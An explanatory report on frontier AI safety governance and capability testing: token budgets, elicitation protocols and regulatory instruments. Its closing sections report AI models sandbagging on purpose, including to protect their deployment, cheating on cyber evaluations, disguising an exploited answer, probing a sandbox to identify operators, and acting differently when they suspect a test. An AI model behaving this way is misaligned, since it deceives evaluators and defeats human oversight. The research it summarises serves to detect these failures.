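The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems in unintended ways, as happened in several recent incidents. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. In the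 fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

If a team tests a new model for hacking ability and sets the wrong token budget, for instance, the internal checkers might notice. If they don't, or if a manager tells them to keep quiet, the outside auditor may still find the error and can report it to the board. This only works if the layers are independent and have enough access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that auditors do better work when they can see model evaluations, logs and code, but every extra person with access is a security risk. Keeping the audit in-house reduces that risk but makes the auditors less independent.

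The accord also sets a modest standard for the outside audit. Auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as planned even if the plan was to run a few easy tests. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since it holds companies to frameworks they write themselves.

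The accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

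*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made reviews of advanced models mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner will keep trying. Because the Senate never voted on the bill, the episode doesn't show how many senators would support it.

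As of early December 2026, the main instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | What a developer must do | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and Network guidance | Nothing; the practices are advice | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Set up four layers of control and audit, by its own promise | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models with systemic risk | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible withdrawal of the model |
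| EU code of practice | If it signs, follow detailed rules on tests and outside evaluators | It loses an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise its assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

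### Do the companies write their own rules?

Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry. Defenders of the companies' role usually reply that nobody else could write these rules, because the companies have the models and employ many of the people who know how to test them.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines both positions by closely reading a proposal OpenAI published in June 2026. OpenAI suggested a federal law requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI and the companies whose models it evaluates would work out together how to measure the hardest risks, such as loss of control. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

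Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that this requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity. With too few staff, the centre would keep missing its deadlines, and the mandatory test would be optional in practice. The proposal would also override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that before CAISI had working methods, SB 53 would no longer apply and nothing would yet have replaced it.

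Khan also thinks an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. OpenAI wants institutions that can adapt quickly, and given the speed of AI progress, they will have to. Khan proposes using the ordinary procedure for binding American regulations, which requires public notice, a comment period, a stated reason for each change and some distance from the companies. This would slow the updates, but it would also leave a public record of who had asked for what.

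Khan thinks the claim that only companies can do the work is partly right. The government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers, but for frontier evaluations it also needs access to the models, up-to-date methods and the kind of staff that developers employ. Khan argues that it could acquire all three and then test alone, so joint development is a quick way to close the gap but isn't necessary. AISI's record gives this some support, since it built its own cyber ranges and test software and found things that developers wanted to know. It still needed the companies' permission to see their unreleased models, so access looks like the harder problem, though a government can solve it by passing a law.

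Companies can also influence a standard by deciding what counts as safety. OpenAI's proposal covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. It leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination, which most existing AI rules address and companies spend money on every day. Khan calls this choice defensible, since the catastrophic risks are the worst, but also convenient for the developers. NFHA made a similar objection to NIST's draft. These complaints don't prove that companies caused the omission, because governments have their own reasons to put national security first.

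Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. A standard built around public releases favors a company that wants to use its strongest model internally for months before selling it. SB 53's reports on internal use partly address this concern, but they go to a state office, not to the public.

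Companies have sometimes asked for stronger rules than they face. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national legislation, according to TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026). Anthropic's June proposal, as Khan describes it, would let the government block or reverse a release that fails its tests. These proposals are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that companies want to avoid regulation. They fit a subtler version well, because a large company may welcome a costly test that a new competitor can't afford. Whether OpenAI's plan would put new competitors at a disadvantage depends on who has to take the test and who pays for it, which the proposal doesn't specify.

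Political spending adds to the suspicion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reports. In a September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. These facts suggest that many people will not trust a standard just because the industry's best engineers helped write it, though they are not evidence about the quality of any particular test.

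Keeping companies out of the drafting is probably unrealistic, and it would make the tests worse. The stronger criticism is of arrangements where one company writes the safety framework, reports on its own compliance and decides what to black out of the report. OpenAI's proposal adds a yearly outside audit, but the auditor would mainly check whether the company had followed its own framework. Khan suggests fixing in advance what every report must contain, giving a regulator the full version in confidence, and letting someone other than the company settle disputes over what to withhold. Company engineers could still help design the tests, but the companies would have much less control over what others learn from the results.

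## How much does the result depend on the tester's effort?

Even when a law requires a company to test its model, the score depends on how hard the tester tries. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that when AISI raised the token budget on its hacking tasks and changed nothing else, the estimated time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to elicit as much of a model's ability as the purpose of the test requires, which is not always the maximum. People disagree about how much is right for dangerous abilities.

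### Five ways to get more out of a model

Prompting takes the least effort. The tester can show the model a few solved examples, tell it to break the job into steps, or reword an instruction that it keeps misreading. They can also change settings, such as how much the model reasons before it answers. Many failures at this stage are trivial. Guidelines from METR (2024) describe models that wrongly report being unable to use the internet, do half the job and suggest that someone else finish it, or hand in an unchecked answer with most of their token budget unused. A line in the prompt or a little extra training can fix most of these failures, and until they are fixed, the score is a poor measure of ability.

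The result also depends on the scaffold and tools. A model without a command line can't run the code it writes to check whether it works. On long tasks, the scaffold has to manage the model's memory, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. AISI uses "compaction", in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. More elaborate scaffolds have several copies of a model criticise one another, or generate several possible actions at each step and have a second model pick one.

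Elaborate scaffolds are not always better. In one experiment, METR (2024) found that two well-known open-source agents did noticeably worse than its own very plain one, though all three ran on the same model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these coding products from Anthropic and OpenAI with METR's default scaffolds, one of which is a simple loop like CAISI's. Neither product seemed to give its company's model, Opus 4.5 or GPT-5, a longer time horizon.

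A tester can also allow more attempts. If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once has a 5% chance of seeing it succeed. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), and with 45 it reaches 90%.

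Whether the 5% chance of success per attempt or the 64% chance over 20 attempts matters more depends on the attack. For the 64% to matter, the attacker has to be able to recognise a success and keep trying after failures. Someone building a browser attack at home can do both, because running the attack shows whether it works and nobody else sees the failures. In a live network, the first failed attempt may alert the defenders and prevent the other 19. A novice with 20 different laboratory protocols, one of them correct, may have no way to tell which.

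Extra attempts can keep raising a model's score on a set of problems even after they stop helping on some of them. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found that each tenfold increase in attempts often adds a similar amount to the share of problems solved at least once, over a ten-thousandfold range. This happens because the problems differ in difficulty. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 100 attempts already give it a 99% chance of at least one solution, so more attempts on that problem add almost nothing. But the set usually also includes problems that the model solves 0.5% of the time and others that are harder still, and each tenfold increase brings another group within reach.

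The tester can also raise the token budget to allow a longer attempt, instead of allowing more attempts. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given agent task varies within a fairly narrow range. Below that range, the model has almost no chance of solving the task. Ten attempts with a tenth of the necessary budget may therefore all fail, where one full attempt using the same computing power would have succeeded.

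*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind AISI's mid-2026 findings, compared one long run with ten short runs on the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average score by 28 percentage points on medical questions and by 19 on an exam of expert knowledge. On advanced mathematics and on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it added only about 3 points, and only at the largest budgets. Some of the newest models did slightly worse in mathematics with ten short runs than with one long one.

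The last method, fine-tuning, means training the model further, and it is probably the most powerful. *The Elicitation Game* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the models solved examples worked fairly well, but "steering", which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs, did not work well. The researchers hid these abilities on purpose, so the results may not apply to abilities that are hard to reach for other reasons.

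Training can also teach the model something new, and then the test no longer measures what the model could do before. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that if testers train a model on the task they want to measure, even a weak model may learn it, but improvement from training on different tasks may not carry over. Training on human demonstrations can even limit a model's performance, because models do some tasks differently from people. For example, in one set of AI research tasks, the agents checked their score about eight times as often as the people did.

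Outside testers often cannot choose whether to train a model, because a developer that keeps the weights private decides who else may train it.

### AISI's protocol

With this many choices, testers can easily fool themselves. AISI found that elicitation methods were inconsistent and carried over poorly from one model or task to another. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising them and published the result in July 2025. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that covers roughly these steps:

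1. Measure how the model does with an ordinary set-up, as a baseline for judging later improvements.
2. Choose the type of analysis, then run a small pilot study before paying for the full experiment.
3. Find and fix glaring failures, and make sure that the model is using its tools properly.
4. Work through the prompting techniques that might help, including asking the model to reason step by step.
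5. Keep the tasks used for these improvements apart from the tasks used for the final score.
6. Report the results in a common format, including the changes that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

The fifth step guards against overstating ability. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 50 questions, and the model has an even chance of answering each question correctly whichever prompt is used. Luck alone will make the scores vary, with a standard error of about 7 points, and the best of the 20 prompts will score about 63% on average. A tester who reports that figure overstates the model's ability by about 13 points, because the winning prompt would average 50% on new questions.

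AISI's solution, which the Network also recommends, is to use separate tasks for first trials, tuning and the final score. No task may appear in more than one group, and nobody should look at the final group during tuning. The Network calls failure to separate tuning from final testing one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The usual proportions are only a rule of thumb, because the number of tasks in a group matters more than its share of the total. For example, a set of 10,000 questions doesn't need 7,000 of them for tuning.

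Testers should record the settings they tried and abandoned. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the final set-up gave the model a fair test or the tester stopped trying too early.

Knowing when to stop is harder. In 2024, METR proposed a rule based on why the model failed. A "spurious" failure, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Under this rule, the tester should always correct it, even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. The tester should try to reduce such failures on the practice tasks, but leave alone any that appear in the final test. Some failures fall in between because a fix for one task would cause trouble on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes on a short task but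 run out of tokens on a long one.

Under METR's procedure, the tester may stop tuning after removing the spurious failures and dealing with every major cause of the others, or after dealing with the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing. A third party can check the work by reading the transcripts of the failed attempts. METR hadn't tried the whole procedure when it published it, and called its recommendations informed guesses. Still, the procedure requires evidence beyond the score. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an account of AISI's practice, explains that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether a bit more engineering would get the model through more tasks.

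### What larger token budgets revealed

Until late 2025, testers had a fairly good reason to keep token budgets small. Most agents lost track of their work or got stuck, and extra tokens helped little. In a study published in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that extra tokens now did help agents with hacking tasks.

AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and sees the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved with more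 tokens, but by less.

In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add a little over 5 points. Each doubling takes more extra tokens than the last, from 2 million for the first to 50 million for the doubling that starts at 50 million.

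Even with the large budgets, a single attempt was cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest runs cost nearly $100. Testing becomes expensive for an institute because it repeats many tasks many times, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If attempts cost $10 each and 5% of them work, a success costs $200. When the budget per attempt is very small, the cost per success is very high because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more of the money goes to attempts that can no longer succeed. The two organisations suggest using the budget with the lowest cost per success as a guide to how much a test needs. That budget is a good guide to what an economical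 criminal would spend, but testing at that level is a poor way to find the limit of a model's ability, because an attacker with a valuable target would pay more.

The study covered only cyber tasks, had too few repeats to estimate success rates precisely, and couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds'. AISI also noted that METR's results suggested a weaker effect for some software engineering.

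AISI's next study therefore went beyond hacking. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models (three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI) on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. All the models used the same simple scaffold with compaction. On each attempt, a model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

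McFadyen and colleagues then compared the score at the top of the usual budget range with the score at their own much higher limit:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
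| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. A model answering a medical question has nothing to check its answer against. If AISI is right, tests with small budgets may not understate models' ability on written biology questions by much, though the study didn't test those.

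AISI's summary of the same research reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This figure and the small gains in software engineering can both be right, because published tests of this kind often already allow several million tokens. A tester misses a lot by stopping at 1 million tokens but very little by stopping at 7 million.

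The study also used earlier AISI data on 71 short hacking tasks and the cyber range "The Last Ones". On the short tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the range, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, the oldest at a low score and the newest, Mythos Preview, at a high one. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier paper on AISI's ranges, compared seven models released up to February 2026 and found no levelling off.

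Small token budgets lower scores most on long tasks. AISI compared the length of 289 hacking and software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them. An agent uses roughly thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. No model completed "The Last Ones", about 20 hours' work for an expert, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed budget is therefore most likely to run out on the longest tasks, and the tester records those unfinished tasks as failures.

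The token budget affects the apparent speed of progress as well as the scores. AISI's estimate that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months came from tests with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a larger budget widens the gap between them. For models released over the previous year, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month trend became 60% steeper, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months, and time horizons would grow about seventeenfold in a year instead of almost sixfold. This is only a rough illustration, because the two estimates cover different periods.

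The longest cyber task that AISI described earlier in 2026 took an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour time horizon is probably extrapolated from a fitted curve. The size of the change is therefore much less well established than its direction.

Comparisons between different countries' models may also depend on the token budget. GLM-5.2 lagged further behind American models on "The Last Ones" than on AISI's short tasks. "The Last Ones" needs far more tokens, but it also differs from those tasks in other ways. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets, over a wide range of budgets, and publishing the whole curve instead of a single score.

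### How much ability is left to find?

Estimates of how much elicitation can raise a score go back to 2023, and most of the old figures no longer apply. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that people apply to a model after its main training, such as step-by-step prompting, web browsing and choosing the best of many answers. They compared the techniques by "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training computation would have to increase to improve performance as much as the technique does.

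Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, and some matched an increase of more than 20-fold. Any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. This was alarming because far more organisations could afford to improve a frontier model than to train one. The estimates were rough, though, as Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. A large gain in one area also often came with little gain in another. One method of training models to follow instructions was worth a 3,900-fold increase in computation on that task, but nothing on many other language tests.

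METR ran an experiment on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. GPT-4 completed 5% of them in its raw form, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, completed 30%. METR then raised the rate to 38% by adding better tools, better prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step, but this last gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that testing a model before its developer has trained it to follow instructions is a serious mistake, but that outsiders will struggle to improve a model much once the developer has done that training well.

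Later events support the second half of that conclusion for prompts and scaffolds. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so training already provides many of the gains that Davidson and colleagues counted. A commenter on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, has brought out much of the easily reached ability, but accepts that models may still fall short of their potential on messy jobs where success is hard to check. METR's failure to find an advantage in the specialised coding products also supports this part of the conclusion, as does McFadyen and colleagues' finding that ten short runs help newer models less than older ones.

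Testers today probably have less to gain from clever prompts than in 2023, and much more to gain from a larger token budget. In METR's 2024 experiment, agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. In 2026, models were still improving on AISI's hacking tasks with a hundred times as many.

### How much effort is enough?

One approach is for testers to try as hard as the people who might misuse the model. In 2024 AISI wrote that it aimed to adjust its effort to the risk. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should sound like a novice wrote them, and testers might even copy them from recordings of real novices. If the worry is a well-funded group, testers should put in more specialised work. AISI's later protocol adds that attackers differ in how well they can judge a model's output and how much computing power they can buy.

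Redwood Research compares the labour and skill of testers and attackers. A red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try, and would be better at the work. If that team can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. The argument doesn't cover a hostile state, which could hire more people than the tester. It also holds only for a while, because outsiders keep publishing better methods. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, testers can repeat the test with each new method, and the developer can react if the result changes.

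Once a developer has published a model's weights, the red team has to match the efforts of everyone who will ever work on the model. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a team to match the whole machine learning research community. For such models, trying as hard as a realistic attacker is nearly the same as looking for the model's maximum capability.

The case for searching for a model's maximum capability is that testers are bad at predicting who the attackers will be and what resources they will have. METR's guidelines point out that a thief might fine-tune a stolen model, and that many users will try many different ideas on a widely used one. A determined search also makes it harder for a developer to pass by adjusting a model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

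Outside testers are poorly placed to conduct such a search. In 2024 AISI planned three levels of testing before release. Automated tests could take a few days, plus about a week for checking and reporting. If those raised concerns, tests with some expert work would take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests could take several weeks. The developer, by contrast, has had the model or earlier versions of it for months. Its engineers know how they trained it, can fine-tune it and have probably built the best scaffold for it.

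When testers have only brief access to models, they also have to choose between depth and fairness. AISI asked how much effort they should then spend on tailoring the test to each model. A tester who spends two weeks on one model and two days on another learns more about the first, but can no longer compare the two models' scores. Using the same set-up for every model is fairer but, like using the same prompt, may understate what the models can do.

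Developers can make up for some of this by giving testers advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a version without refusals, permission to do some fine-tuning, and the developer's best scaffold and prompts. METR's finding about commercial scaffolds suggests that the scaffold and prompts may now help less than it seems. A large token budget would help more, at least in hacking, and a developer can provide it without revealing any secrets.

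METR's guidelines also ask testers to sign a statement that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. A second team can later try to prove them wrong. This wouldn't give testers more time, but it would make the effects of having too little time visible, because an honest tester with ten days of access might refuse to sign.

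### Should testers add a safety margin?

Testers cannot try methods that nobody has invented yet, so Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which a developer takes precautions while a model is still some way below the level considered dangerous. METR recommended a similar margin to allow for improvements that the developer, or someone who stole the model, might make before the next round of tests.

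It is hard to choose the size of the margin. METR's own experiment could justify 8 points or 26, depending on whether the developer had already trained the model well. A commenter on *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* argues that ruling out an ability under every future method would require a basic scientific understanding of AI that doesn't exist. If so, any margin for undiscovered methods is a guess, and critics can fairly call a large one arbitrary.

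The objection is weaker when more money is all that's needed to supply the missing ability. Testers can measure how a score rises with the token budget and extrapolate. In AISI's example of a model that goes from 5% to 30%, each doubling of the budget adds a little over 5 points. If token prices fell by 90%, an attacker could buy about 3.3 more doublings for the same money, which would add about 18 points if each doubling kept adding the same amount. A tester could use 18 points as the margin for that price drop and support the figure with data.

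AISI is working on ways to predict the results of runs with large token budgets from runs with small ones. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more tokens don't let a model complete harder tasks. Neither would help if a new technique made performance rise faster with added tokens, or if a model underperformed on purpose.

### Does maximum effort exaggerate the danger?

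Critics of maximal elicitation say it describes an attacker who doesn't exist. Few criminals will run a model for 50 million tokens with its refusals removed, in a scaffold tuned by experts. METR's rule of counting some failed attempts as successes raises the score further. Some of the methods in the token-budget studies are also generous. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later changed its answer. When they looked only at runs without feedback and counted just the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, most of all in medicine. Scores didn't fall in software engineering, because models that found a right answer kept it.

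Testers can also help a model by telling it when it is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its success rate by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 without it. A hacker gets such feedback because the attack either works or fails, but an attacker who asks a question that no one around them can answer does not.

The usual reply is that a capability score is only one input to a risk model, not an estimate of risk. If testers lower the score to account for unskilled attackers, and the risk model then makes the same adjustment, the final risk estimate will be too low. It is cleaner to measure the model's full ability first, then adjust once and openly, so that others can dispute the adjustment.

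Publishing the whole curve of scores against budgets makes it practical to assess different kinds of attacker. The score at a small budget is relevant to a teenager with a cheap subscription, and the score at a large one to a state or a criminal company. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want both measured. AISI adds that the gap between the two groups will narrow, because token prices keep falling and an attack that is too expensive this year may be affordable next year. Scaffolds spread too, since a novice can download one that took an expert months to write.

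The reply works better for hacking than for biology. A hacking agent can carry out much of an attack itself, so an unskilled person with $10 and a good scaffold gets close to the ability the tester measured. In biology, a person has to act on the model's help, so the score from a tester's maximum effort can measure the model accurately but still poorly predict what a novice could do with it.

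## Can a model distort its own test?

Better prompts and larger token budgets can't bring out a model's full ability if the model deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging. A developer can sandbag too, for example by training the model to fail a particular test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, is a separate problem. It doesn't lower a score by itself, since a model may detect that a practice server is fake and still do its best to break in. But an aware model can behave differently after the test, in which case even a well-run test is a poor guide to its behavior in real use.

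In ordinary elicitation, testers treat failures as accidents they can fix. A model that fails on purpose can keep failing after the fix, even with a larger token budget. Repeated attempts don't solve the problem either, because they aren't independent if the model fails whenever it recognises the test.

There is very strong evidence that models can underperform when told to. There is some evidence, mostly from staged situations, that they also do it unprompted, and very little that they do it to get through real safety tests.

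### Underperforming on instruction

In *AI Sandbagging* (June 2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects. The models did so and still did well on harmless questions. The researchers also trained models to hide specific knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. Those models are now out of date, but newer ones follow instructions better, so they can probably do the same.

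It is less clear whether a tester would notice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that AISI ran with researchers from Anthropic and the non-profit FAR.AI. A red team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions while the others were harmless decoys. A blue team had to tell them apart. According to AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the exercise covered ten detection methods, which relied on the model's answers, its internal activity or further training.

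The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. "The red team won," wrote Jordan Taylor and Joseph Bloom, two of the researchers. The result shows that the methods were not reliable, but five models are too few to show that they were worse than guessing. A team that tossed a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time. The red team had trained its models to sandbag, and a model that started sandbagging on its own might be easier or harder to catch.

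Studying the answers failed to identify the sandbagging models because their answers looked convincingly like those of weaker models. Further training was much better at recovering the hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been.

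That ambiguity matters less than it seems when testing for dangerous capabilities, because the tester mainly needs to know what the model can do. As long as the training didn't teach the skill itself, the tester can report the higher score without deciding why the first one was low.

### Underperforming unprompted

The best-known early case of a model deliberately scoring low comes from a December 2024 test by Apollo Research. Apollo gave models multiplication problems, along with documents warning that a score above 50% would lead the developer to remove their multiplication skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the problems right when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had a reason to do badly. In the main version, Apollo also gave the models a goal that the skill would help them reach, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet held back even without that goal. Apollo's documents made failing the obvious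 choice, although nobody told the model to fail.

In a later case without such a set-up, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a way to exploit a flaw in a task, wavered between several answers, and submitted one that looked less suspicious, according to its *System Card* (2026). Its stated reason was to avoid looking like a cheat, not to appear less capable. Anthropic called the pattern concerning and had not seen it in earlier models, though those may have found fewer chances to cheat. The case suggests that a model can adjust its answers to suit an imagined examiner without trying to hide a dangerous skill.

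Apollo's tests of Meta's model Muse Spark come closest to supporting the more alarming claim. In its reasoning, the model mentioned Apollo and METR by name and described scenarios as typical traps for testing alignment. It also sandbagged to protect its deployment. This is evidence that a model may underperform when it believes its release depends on the result. But evaluators built these scenarios to look for such behaviour, and the results don't show how often a model would do the same in an ordinary biology or hacking test.

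Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a search for sandbagging in ordinary tests. The company sampled 500 transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cyber tests, and a second model rated each one for signs that Mythos 5.1 had considered sandbagging or done it. None scored above 1 out of 10. One transcript stood out as strange, but only because Mythos 5.1's output had broken down into gibberish. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also found no sandbagging.

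Finding no signs of sandbagging in 500 transcripts would rule out a rate above about 0.6% with 95% confidence if sandbagging always left visible signs. The limit would rise to about 3% if the second model could spot only one case in five. Nobody knows the true detection rate, and the blue team's poor result is a reason not to assume it is high. Anthropic calls the check "lightweight", and in its August risk report it lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

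The known distortion in UK AISI's cyber tests is mostly cheating, which inflates scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating is easier to find than sandbagging, because a transcript may show the model opening a solution file, whereas a model that fails on purpose can look just like one that can't do the task.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

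By 2025 models could often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as one or the other. They scored the answers by AUC, which is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. A score of 0.83 means that, given one randomly chosen transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time.

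An agent can also investigate its surroundings. In April 2026 UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. The company found signs that Mythos Preview considered it might be in a test, without saying so, in about 29% of the behavioural test transcripts.

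Anthropic has since adopted a narrower measure. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the tested model's awareness of the test is linked to a specific choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) compares the published shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which were 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures come from audits of behaviour, many of them in odd or extreme situations, so the share in a plain chemistry quiz could be very different.

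cheema's complaint is that Anthropic publishes these rates but says little or nothing about how awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does. A rate of 43% would be harmless if the model did the same thing either way, and serious if it misbehaved whenever it thought nobody was checking.

Anthropic has published more about the effect for some earlier models. According to the news service Upstox, it found a "moderate effect" for Opus 4.6, which generally acted more safely when it suspected a test. When Anthropic suppressed models' internal signals of test awareness, deception rose, and it did so more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, but altering a model's internal activity can have side effects.

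*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect from a much simpler experiment. peralice gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53%. A tester who saw only the 7% would underestimate Fable 5.2's rate without the line by a factor of about five. peralice did the work in a couple of days, using one blunt sentence in one artificial task, and calls the results very tentative.

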